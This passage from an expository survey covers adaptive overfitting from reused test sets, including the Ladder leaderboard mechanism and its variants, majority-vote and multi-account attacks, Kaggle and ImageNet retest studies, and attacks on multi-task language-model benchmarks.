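The published record can then be wrong by at most t + η, because the Ladder may also ignore an improvement of up to η. Setting both t and η to 0.05 limits the error to ten percentage points. For 1,000 submissions and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 50,000 examples. At the same settings, Thresholdout's proven guarantee needed about 87 million, and splitting the holdout needed 530,000.

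The Ladder can use so few because it only has to track the best submission so far, whereas Thresholdout has to answer every query accurately. Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any time in the competition, between the published record and the true error rate of the best model submitted up to then. Hardt and Ullman proved that no practical algorithm can answer very many adaptive queries accurately, but their proof does not apply to the Ladder's weaker guarantee.

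A smaller step makes the record more precise but allows more updates, which leak more. *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* gives a short derivation of the best compromise. For the guarantee to hold, 2t²n has to be about as large as (1/η) × log(k/η). Setting t equal to η turns this into 2η³n ≈ log(k/η), so the best η is proportional to the cube root of log(k/η)/n. Blum and Hardt's final bound on the leaderboard error is of order

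(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k/n), even if entrants choose all their models in advance. Among k equally good models, the luckiest will appear better than the rest by about that much, so the organiser cannot reliably recognise a model that is truly better by a smaller margin. The table compares these rates with the √(k/n) error of a leaderboard that publishes every score, using n = 10,000 and omitting constants.

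| Submissions | Every score published | Ladder's upper bound | Lower bound for any leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.115 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.123 | 0.030 |

An organiser who expects only a hundred submissions gains little from the Ladder by this measure. Its advantage appears as submissions accumulate, because the test set it needs grows only with the logarithm of their number. Allouah and Duchi observe that, for a fixed accuracy, the Ladder needs a test set of the same order of size as if the models had been fixed in advance. As the allowed error α shrinks, however, the number of examples needed grows with 1/α³ instead of 1/α².

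### Letting the data set the step

An organiser has to choose the step size η before knowing how good the submissions will be. If the step is too large, the leaderboard hardly changes, and if it is too small, the protection is weak. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a parameter-free version that adjusts the step to each comparison.

This version stores which questions the record holder got wrong. For a new submission, it calculates the difference between the two models' errors on each question and the standard deviation s of those differences. It updates the record only if the new error rate is lower by more than s/√n, which is one standard error of the difference. It then publishes the new error rate, rounded to the nearest 1/n.

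The required gain is smaller when the two models make similar mistakes. If they disagree on 4 per cent of 10,000 questions, s is about 0.2 and a gain of 0.2 percentage points is enough. If they disagree on 36 per cent, s is about 0.6 and the gain has to be 0.6 points. This rule suits competitions because the leading entries are often similar.

Blum and Hardt call their use of the test primarily heuristic. A threshold of one standard error is lenient, since a model that is no better would pass roughly 15 per cent of the time. The calculation also ignores the number of comparisons and how earlier feedback influences later models.

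In simulations with 4,000 public labels, the parameter-free version still withstood a majority-vote attack adapted to it, in which the attacker combined only the lists that had set a new record. The final score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of k random lists. But Zheng found a different attack that succeeds. The entrant starts with a list that is half "yes" and half "no", and in each later submission swaps one "yes" with one "no". If both changes are correct, the error rate falls by 2/n. This exceeds the required gain of about √2/n, so the Ladder announces a new record and the entrant learns two answers. A fixed step of one percentage point would hide such small changes.

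To see whether the rule would disturb an honest competition, Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from the Photo Quality competition through the parameter-free version. The rankings barely changed. In the top ten of the private leaderboard, the entries in sixth and eighth place swapped, and on the public leaderboard the entries in fifth through seventh place changed order. They then compared the leader of Kaggle's public leaderboard with each of the other top-ten entries on the private data. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader, so changes in order among such close entries mean little.

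The replay shows that the Ladder would have barely reduced accuracy in this competition. The replay could not show much benefit, because there was little overfitting to remove. The teams had also chosen their submissions after seeing Kaggle's full scores, so the replay cannot show what they would have done with less feedback.

### The shaky Ladder

The fixed-step Ladder also has a weakness, which Hardt exploited in 2017. It soon stops giving feedback on random guesses, because records become hard to beat. But an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can keep getting feedback. The attacker first gets the easy questions wrong on purpose. Each later submission combines new random guesses on the hard questions with enough corrected easy answers to bring the total close to the threshold, so the record changes only if the guesses are lucky. The attacker can repeat this until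 the easy questions run out, and then take a majority vote as before.

Hardt uses this idea to prove that if a leaderboard publishes something close to the measured error rate at every update, its own error cannot be smaller than order n^(−1/3). This limit applies to both of Blum and Hardt's versions. Hardt's solution, the shaky Ladder, adds random noise to the comparison with the record and to the published score, and draws new noise after each update. Like Thresholdout, it relies on the sparse vector technique, so only updates add to its privacy loss.

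With n examples, the shaky Ladder's error is of order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithms. For 10,000 examples, n^(−0.4) is 0.025, compared with 0.046 for n^(−1/3). Hardt also shows that any better rate would improve on the best known methods for answering adaptive queries in general, so further progress is likely to be difficult.

In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n was enough to remove most of the majority-vote attack's effect. For n = 10,000, that is three percentage points. If the organiser added this much noise to all 400 scores in the earlier example, the attacker would often misjudge which lists to reverse, and the final list would score about 51 per cent instead of 56. But this much noise can also swap the ranks of two honest entrants who are a point or two apart.

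### Entrants with many accounts

The Ladder limits feedback using each entrant's record, and a new account has none, so its first submission always receives a score. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission therefore sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard, and can carry out the full majority-vote attack.

Zheng extended the guarantee to an entrant with M accounts. Each account can have about 1/η updates, so the total is M/η, and the number of examples needed for an error of α is of order

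M log k/α³.

Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as many examples as one. For 1,000 submissions, an error of ten percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, Zheng's formula gives about 17,500 examples for one account and 154,000 for ten. The figure for one account is lower than Blum and Hardt's 50,000 because Zheng uses a tighter count of the possible histories. Even with one account, an error of one percentage point requires about a million examples, leaving out constants and the logarithm. Zheng notes that most competitions don't have that many, and those that do might use them better as training data. These figures are upper bounds, though, and Zheng knew of no attack that reaches them.

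An entrant with two accounts can work out every correct answer on a leaderboard that publishes exact ranks but no scores. The entrant submits a list of answers from account A, then changes one answer and submits the new list from account B. If B ranks above A, the change was right. The entrant then changes another answer, submits from A, checks whether A overtakes B, and continues this way through the list. Zheng concludes that a leaderboard must sometimes show unequal entrants as tied, which the Ladder does by rounding. With η = 0.01, accuracies of 0.636 and 0.644 both appear as 0.64.

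Because rounding already achieves much of the Ladder's effect, Zheng would remove the separate margin from the algorithm and publish the best score so far, rounded to the nearest η. An improvement of half a step can then be enough to change the published score. In the earlier run, the third submission, at 0.292, would already have appeared as 0.29.

Organisers usually forbid extra accounts, but enforcing the ban requires detecting them. Blum and Hardt suggest an alternative that works without knowing who submitted what. The organiser runs one copy of the Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. A new submission has to beat the record for a place by the full margin, whichever account it comes from, so a newcomer who does not clearly beat anyone learns very little.

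### What entrants lose

Some improvements the Ladder hides are real. In the earlier run, the third model's error rate was 0.8 percentage points lower than the first's, but the leaderboard showed no change. If those two models disagreed on 4 per cent of 10,000 questions, 0.8 points would be four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be luck. Small gains still count later, because each new model is compared with the published record and several gains together will eventually pass the threshold. But the entrant can't tell from the leaderboard which changes helped.

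A one-point step hides more useful information on some benchmarks than on others. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far the top score on a language-model leaderboard exceeds the model's real performance because the luckiest model tends to come first. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. A one-point step would still let through meaningless differences on the benchmark with the largest correction, and could hide several real improvements on the one with the smallest.

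Coarse feedback also makes it harder to notice a bug that ruins half of a model's answers. Entrants can detect such a bug by testing on their own labelled data, but those with little of it depend more on the leaderboard.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how much this loss matters by giving AI agents even less feedback than the Ladder does. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus, developed models for eight tasks, from classifying images to language modelling. After each submission they learned only whether it had beaten their previous best, with no score and no minimum margin. On all eight tasks, their models matched or slightly exceeded the performance on separate data of models from agents given full numerical scores.

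Bertran and colleagues infer that the agents were mostly choosing between approaches different enough that a yes or no was enough. The holdout was not the agents' only source of guidance, because they all had large training sets, with 100 million tokens of text for language modelling and at least 20,000 examples for each of the other seven tasks. An entrant trying to gain the last tenth of a point might have more need of numerical scores.

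Because the feedback is so limited, the guarantee is also useful for test sets of ordinary size. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the scores of all the record-setting models are simultaneously within a set margin of their true values, with 95 per cent confidence. That margin rises from 2.4 points for the first record to 4.7 for the seventh, because about 14 million different sequences of leaderboard answers can lead to the seventh record and only one can lead to the first.

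Like Thresholdout, the Ladder hides small differences from rivals and buyers but still shows them large leads. It also shows them when a competitor makes a clear advance. Blum and Hardt wondered whether requiring a clear improvement would also lead entrants to submit better work, but they could not test this by replaying old submissions.

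## Kaggle and ImageNet retested for overfitting

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to withstand entrants who submit random guesses, but most developers are trying to build better models. Two studies from 2019 measured how much adaptive overfitting these developers cause. One compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. The other collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had reused for almost ten years. Both found far less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows.

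### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle entrants do not see their private scores until a competition ends, so they can overfit to the public examples but have little opportunity to overfit to the private ones. If Kaggle splits the test set at random, the gap between a submission's public and private scores is a noisy estimate of adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) measured this gap in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these competitions, 34 used accuracy as the score.

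The table shows the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions. Two columns give theoretical gaps in percentage points, ignoring constants. One uses √(k/n), for an attacker who exploits every exact score, and the other uses √(ln k/n), for models that entrants fixed in advance. The last column gives the approximate gap that Roelofs and colleagues observed among the top 10 per cent of submissions, where overfitting should be worst.

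| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Worst case | Fixed in advance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 38 | 0.6 | near zero |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 64 | 1.3 | public about 1 higher |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | over 100 | 5.6 | private about 1 higher |
| Cdiscount images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 11 | 0.4 | near zero |

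None of the observed gaps is larger than a list of models fixed in advance could produce by chance. The worst-case column exaggerates the danger because it assumes that one attacker controls every submission. The submissions were split among many teams, and Kaggle limits how often each team may submit. Roelofs and colleagues say their findings call such limits into question, but the competitions they studied already had them.

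A finer test did find signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of its right and wrong answers would produce a gap as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were common in most of the four competitions. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected if teams were adapting to the public examples. But the calculation treats similar submissions as independent, and in a test set of 200,000 examples even a tiny gap is statistically significant. Mild overfitting probably occurred, with an effect of a point or less.

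Five of the 34 competitions had larger average gaps. In one, the organisers had not properly randomised the data split. In three others, the public or private part of the test set had between 90 and 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as outliers, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, so they do not offer the same reassurance about small ones.

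*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, credits this study with showing that public rankings predict private ones. But Roelofs and colleagues chose not to analyse changes in rank, because entrants with nearly equal scores can swap many places through luck alone. They showed that private scores were close to public ones, which preserves the order of entrants only where their scores differ by more than the noise.

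### New images for old benchmarks

Models tested on ImageNet sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and those tested on CIFAR-10 sort tiny images into ten. Neither dataset had unused private test data, so Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original collection process for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew images from the same sources, matched the original time period closely for ImageNet, and gave label checkers the original instructions. This produced 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

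The models they tested scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. By one measure, the ImageNet drop equalled about five years of progress. Sampling error was about one point either way, too small to explain the drops.

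Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true score on old kind of image) + (true score on old kind − true score on new kind) + (true score on new kind − new score).

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two kinds of image, and the third is sampling error. Separating the first two requires comparing many models. Later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the same test, so if overfitting caused the drop, theirs should have been the largest.

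They lost the least. The new scores closely followed a straight line:

- CIFAR-10: new score = 1.69 × old score − 72.7
- ImageNet: new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A ten-point improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about eleven points on the new one. The rankings barely changed. The top ImageNet model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but both scored 72.2 per cent on the new test.

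A harder test would produce the steep CIFAR-10 line even if better models coped no better with change, because a model near 100 per cent has few borderline images to lose. Recht and colleagues illustrate this by converting each accuracy into a position on a normal curve, where a uniform rise in difficulty moves every model down by the same distance. A shift of 0.45 standard deviations turns 98.4 per cent into 95.5 and 85.6 into 73.0. In the retest, the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5, and a much older method fell from 85.6 to 73.1.

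Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test to see how much the choice of images matters. They had shown online workers a grid of candidate photographs and asked them to select those belonging to a category. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it.

| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
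| Those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, but accuracy varies by 14 points between them. Selection frequency does not fully explain the original drop, because models did 12 points worse on the matched set even though its average frequency was almost the same as the original images' 0.71. Recht and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that the images differ in some other way. They also concede that overfitting could have reduced every model's accuracy by roughly the same number of points without changing the rankings. Kaggle's random splits are better evidence against this possibility because they remove the difference in difficulty.

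### Why reuse did so little damage

Hardt co-wrote the papers behind four explanations for these results. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may unintentionally imitate the Ladder by building on a new result only when it clearly beats the record. This would limit the useful feedback they get, however many models they test. But neither 2019 study recorded which scores developers acted on, and Kaggle teams could see all their own scores. Bertran and colleagues' experiment shows that AI agents can work well when their only feedback is about new records, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show that people work this way. Allouah and Duchi proved in 2026 that the protection can weaken when a leaderboard ranks models by many criteria.

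When two models make the same mistakes, chance in the choice of test images affects their scores in the same way, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with 62 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough, by the ordinary calculation, to score about 257,000 models to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. Allowing for similarity raises this number about fourfold. If some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent, it rises to about 100 million.

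These figures apply to models that developers fix in advance. If a developer responds to exact scores, there are about 2.5 billion possible third submissions in the worst case, so even 100 million is not enough. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity also helps with adaptive choices, but only if all the models a developer might have built, including those it never built, resemble one another. They found high similarity among models from an automatic search that adapts to its results. A random sample of these models agreed on 97.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 94 per cent if their mistakes were independent.

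Tests are harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers. Random guesses on a two-answer test of 50,000 questions have scores that vary by about 0.22 percentage points. With 1,000 possible answers, they vary by only 0.014 points, so an attacker gains much less by selecting lucky guesses. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. Their best attack on ImageNet used an existing model to narrow each image to its two most likely categories. It gained about three points after 5,000 submissions, compared with about 32 in the worst case for a two-answer test of that size.

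This cannot be the whole explanation. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and researchers have probably tuned models more on it than on ImageNet, but it showed no clearer sign of overfitting. Forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure usually used for yes-or-no problems, and most of their public and private scores also agreed well.

**Forgetful developers.** In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019), a "progressive" analyst gives each past score less weight as new ones arrive. If the influence of old information shrinks by a factor λ each round, an evaluator can keep the error growing only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The number of examples needed is proportional to

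log(1/(1 − λ)) / log(1/λ).

This is 1 at λ = 0.5, about 22 at λ = 0.9 and about 460 at λ = 0.99, so the benefit depends on how quickly developers forget. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for "conservative" analysts, who rely mainly on early scores. Both results are theorems about idealised developers, and the Kaggle data cannot show whether real entrants behave like either kind. An entrant who records every score and weighs them all equally, as in the majority-vote attack, matches neither.

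Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these causes. Similarity has the most direct support, because they measured it in real models.

### What carries over to language models

Some of this protection is weaker for language models. MMLU, a widely quoted benchmark, has 14,042 questions, more than the 10,000 minimum suggested for Kaggle. But each question has only four possible answers, compared with ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

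In an October 2026 experiment, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models, including small language models, on two image tasks and three language tasks. The language tasks were recognising whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether a sentence is grammatical. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They then compared the version that scored best on separate validation data with the version that scored best on the test.

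Choosing versions by their test scores raised those scores significantly on all five tasks, but usually by less than the variation from splitting the data differently. Both methods often chose the same version. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test, the rankings stayed essentially the same. But the 30 settings were random and not based on earlier scores, so the experiment measures the effect of picking a lucky setting once, not of a developer repeating this for years. The language models also had at most 142 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot.

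The result depends on everyone tuning equally. Fregonara and colleagues warn that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data. They cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single deliberately tuned model reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. A strategic participant wants this advantage over rivals who don't tune on the test data.

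Contamination upsets rankings in a similar way, because a model that has seen more of the test, or more material like it, can outrank a better one. Developers of ImageNet models mostly trained on the same data, but language-model developers train on vast collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. A drop in scores on newly written questions could therefore come from contamination, adaptive overfitting or harder questions. The ImageNet replication shows how large the effect of harder questions can be.

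ISED's split into published and withheld questions mainly reveals contamination, although developers can also tune on the published questions as often as they like. To detect adaptive overfitting as well, the evaluator needs a third part that it leaves unused until the end. A higher score on the withheld part than on this third part indicates adaptive overfitting. Writing all the questions together and dividing them at random keeps the three parts equally difficult. Small effects take many questions to detect. If a model gets 80 per cent right, each part needs about 13,000 questions for a one-point gap to reach two standard errors.

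### Hardt's case for rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) acknowledges that researchers may overfit to benchmarks and that test scores give a distorted picture of what models can do. An essay with the same title, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised locking test sets away, but developers put them online for anyone to use, and the field still advanced.

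His explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. As evidence he cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its creators made as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt does not expect language-model rankings to be as stable. To correct for unequal preparation, he proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. This requires access that a developer may not want to give an outside evaluator. It also doesn't solve the problem of combining many tasks into one ranking, where adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. Replacing the questions regularly has limits too. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning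 Benchmarks*, Hardt's group proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when evaluators keep collecting questions designed to make the latest models fail.

Evaluation also becomes harder once models outperform the people who grade them. Evaluators can use other models as judges, but these give higher scores to output like their own. Hardt reports that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) summarised his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but not unfixable.

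### When limited feedback is worth its cost

For a large test whose readers mainly want a ranking, the 2019 studies give little reason to hide scores from honest developers, and hiding them may even do harm. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) found that successful entrants in six contests reused their own validation data heavily without overfitting much. It suggests that a fall in the public score may have warned them when they began to overfit, but the Ladder would have hidden that fall.

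The case for limiting feedback is stronger when a test has only a few hundred questions, or when one participant can gain by tuning harder than the others. It is also stronger when a decision depends on the score itself, such as a limit on how dangerous a model may be, because a one-point error can then change the outcome even if every model keeps its rank. But limiting feedback can prevent only adaptive overfitting. It would not have prevented the 12-point difference in scores between two valid sets of ImageNet photographs, so an official who relies on a fixed threshold also has to examine how the evaluator chose the questions.

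A private final test is often an easier defence. On Kaggle, it defeated Whitehill's attack without restricting earlier scores. This works because a competition ends. A leaderboard that stays open for years has no final round, and whenever the organiser publishes scores on reserved questions, developers can start adapting to those questions too. On such a leaderboard, the Ladder or a similar rule can keep a hidden test useful for longer.

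## Language-model benchmarks that publish many scores

The Ladder leaks little when a leaderboard has one score, because there is only one record to beat. Many language-model benchmarks report a separate score for each of several tasks, and a company that wants help with coding will rank the models differently from one that wants translations. In September 2026 Allouah and Duchi studied how well a test set remains reliable when reused for many rankings. They proved that the Ladder's advantage can disappear with surprisingly few tasks, and they attacked four real benchmarks to test whether the weakness occurs in practice.

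### Three models that are all the best

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and developers submit three models, b₁, b₂ and b₃, in that order. The table gives the models' error rates (lower is better) and their weighted scores under three choices of weights.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Only task 1 counts | Equal weights | Only task 2 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.1** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
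| b₂ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.4 |
| b₃ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.1** |

Each model wins under one of the weightings. A leaderboard that ranks only by the equal-weight average would show b₂ as a new record but not b₃. If users can choose their own weights, the evaluator has to consider all three models.

Allouah and Duchi measure how often a new model can take the lead in this way. Let d be the number of tasks or other criteria, and let a weighting w be a list of d weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The weighted score w · b multiplies each error rate by its weight and adds the results. A sequence of models b₁, …, b_m is separated by a margin γ if, for every model b_t after the first, there is a weighting w_t that users may choose for which

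w_t · b_s − w_t · b_t ≥ γ for every earlier model b_s.

Frontier capacity, written M(d, γ), is the length of the longest such sequence. It is the most models that can each become the best in turn, by a clear margin under some weighting. In the example, b₂ beats b₁ by 0.1 with equal weights, and b₃ beats both earlier models by at least 0.3 when only task 2 counts, so the three are separated by a margin of 0.1.

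With a single criterion and a margin of five percentage points, frontier capacity is 21, because each new leader must lower the error rate by at least 0.05. This is essentially the Ladder's limit on updates. With ten tasks, frontier capacity is 201 if users can rank models on only one task at a time. But if users can combine the tasks in any proportions, it grows exponentially with the number of tasks, even at a fixed margin of about two percentage points.

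### From log k to √k

In Allouah and Duchi's model, each of k submissions comes with a request for one weighting, and the evaluator reports only the best score so far under that weighting. For a fixed error and confidence, they prove that the number of test examples needed per task grows in proportion to

- log k, if the number of criteria stays fixed;
- √k, if there are at least C log k criteria, where C is a constant.

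In between, the amount of test data needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Answering k adaptive queries of any kind also requires on the order of √k data points in the worst case, so once the requirement reaches √k, reporting only the best score no longer reduces it. When submissions rise from 10,000 to a million, log k grows by half, while √k grows tenfold.

The theorem does not give a practical value for C, so an evaluator can't use it to judge whether ten tasks are too many. For a rough idea, Allouah and Duchi ran a simulation in which they submitted 4,096 models, almost all of them random guessers, to a test of 2,000 examples, with weightings chosen to expose as many lucky scores as possible. Of the sizes they tried, the smallest at which every guesser's luck was visible was 36 criteria, or three times log₂ 4,096. At the largest number of submissions, the errors in the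 reported best scores were more than four times as large as with a single weighting.

The proof shows that anyone could use such a leaderboard to answer arbitrary adaptive queries. Suppose an analyst wants to learn μ, the population average of some quantity between −1 and 1. The analyst takes the next profile b_t from a separated sequence and builds a model whose error rate on each task is

(1 − 2ρ) × (error rate in b_t) + ρ(1 + μ), with ρ = γ/4.

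For the three profiles above, γ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.025. With equal weights, the model built on b₂ scores 0.405 + 0.025μ, which lies between 0.38 and 0.43. The model built on b₁ can't score below 0.475, so the b₂ model leads for any μ, and the evaluator has to report its score. A report of 0.410 means μ is 0.2. The analyst can then use that answer to choose a new query and build the next model on b₃. The leaderboard therefore answers one adaptive query per profile in the sequence, and it needs as many examples as any other method of answering them.

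An evaluator who publishes the full table of task scores faces at least the same requirement, because readers can calculate every weighted score from the table. Fixing the weightings in advance doesn't reduce the requirement, because the analyst in the proof knows from the start which weightings to use.

An analyst can recover μ by binary search even if the benchmark names only the winner and gives no scores. The analyst submits two models built on the same profile, one containing μ and the other a known value such as 0. The margin keeps all earlier models out of contention, so the analyst learns from the winner's name whether μ is above or below 0. If it is below, the analyst repeats the comparison with −0.5 on a fresh profile. Five comparisons narrow the range from 2 to about 0.06, apart from any error in naming the winner. Each comparison takes two submissions, which changes the constant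 but not the √k.

### The Frontier Ladder

The simplest extension of the Ladder would update the leaderboard whenever a new model clearly beats the record under the current user's requested weighting, but this can miss important models. Suppose the evaluator has recorded a model with error rates (0, 1) on two tasks, and a model with rates (1, 0) arrives while a user is asking only about the first task. The evaluator discards the new model because it doesn't improve on the first task. When the next user asks about the second task, the leaderboard still shows an error rate of 1, although the discarded model had an error rate of 0.

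Allouah and Duchi's Frontier Ladder instead checks every permitted weighting before discarding anything. For a target error α, it works as follows.

1. The evaluator starts a list with one imaginary model that gets everything wrong. It sets a margin of α/20 and a cap on the number of updates, based on frontier capacity.
2. When a submission arrives, the evaluator measures its error rate on every task without publishing the results.
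3. It finds the weighting under which the new model improves most on the best model in the list.
4. It compares that improvement with the margin, using the same noisy comparison as Thresholdout.
5. If the improvement is too small, the list stays as it is.
6. If the improvement is large enough, the evaluator adds random noise to each of the model's error rates and puts the noisy rates on the list.
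7. It reports the best score on the list under the weighting the user requested.

With enough examples, every report is within α of the best true score under the requested weighting, at the evaluator's chosen confidence level. The number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of frontier capacity, and only logarithmically with the number of submissions. The evaluator can also publish the whole list so that users can try any weighting, which takes about the same number of examples.

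High accuracy requires many more examples, though. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the proven requirement grows with 1/α^(d/2 + 2), so halving the error takes about 6 times as many examples with one criterion, 23 times with five and 128 times with ten. The general limit on updates is also very loose. For five criteria and an error of ten percentage points, it is about ten trillion, far more than the number of submissions any benchmark will receive. Adding noise to the best score each time is then the better method, although the number of examples it needs grows with √k. Allouah and Duchi leave open the problem of finding a simpler rule that works at realistic sizes.

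### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi used archived results from four language-model benchmarks for their attacks. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite are Stanford's collections of standard tasks. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models with public weights.

The attacker submits routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing models and return that model's answer. For HELM Capabilities, the two models were xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3. A random rule, fixed in advance, decides which model answers each question, so a typical router scores about halfway between the two. Some score higher by luck, and the attacker combines these into a final router by majority vote, as in the attack on Kaggle's leaderboard.

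Allouah and Duchi compared two rules for what the leaderboard reveals. Under scalar feedback, the leaderboard publishes a router's average score only if that score is a new record. Under Pareto feedback, it publishes a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The genuine models were submitted first, so a router had to compete with them to have its scores published.

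In each of 250 trials, the researchers randomly split the questions into a reused part, which produced the feedback, and a held-out part about twice as large. The table's last two columns show the average number of random routers whose results the attacker saw.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused questions | Submissions | Revealed, Pareto | Revealed, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 1,018 | 2.2 |
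| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 529 | 2.3 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 12,964 | 0.01 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 1,787 | 1.8 |

On HELM Lite, almost no random router beat the best genuine model's average, so scalar feedback revealed almost nothing. But about 40 per cent of the routers had a combination of scores on the ten tasks that no earlier submission matched, and Pareto feedback revealed them all.

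The next table shows the damage in terms of score gaps and false winners. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best average and the best average on the held-out questions. The table gives its 90th percentile, in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

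| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities with Pareto feedback, its average rank was 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out questions.

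The Pareto attacker needed to see the task scores of both underlying models to know what counted as lucky. The leaderboard revealed both in 93.2, 88.4, 99.2 and 100 per cent of trials, the same as the false-winner rates. This suggests that the attack succeeded whenever the attacker had that information.

Scalar feedback was not safe either. On LiveBench, the attacker saw only about two random routers per trial but still produced a false winner in three quarters of trials. With only 204 questions, the luckiest of about 2,000 routers can beat the genuine models without much help from a majority vote. The difference between the results under scalar and Pareto feedback is therefore a better measure of the harm from publishing several scores than the Pareto figures alone. That difference is clearest on HELM Lite, which also had the smallest score gap under Pareto feedback, probably because it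 had the most questions.

### What a minimum margin hides

Allouah and Duchi then required a clear improvement before the leaderboard revealed anything. Under Pareto feedback, a router had to beat every earlier submission by more than a set margin under at least one weighting. Under scalar feedback, it had to beat the highest previous average by the same margin.

On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a percentage point reduced the false-winner rate from 93.2 to 66.8 per cent with Pareto feedback and from 56.0 to 8.4 per cent with scalar feedback. The margin was much more effective with scalar feedback, which gives a single ranking, because a router that is half a point short on average can still be half a point ahead under some other weighting.

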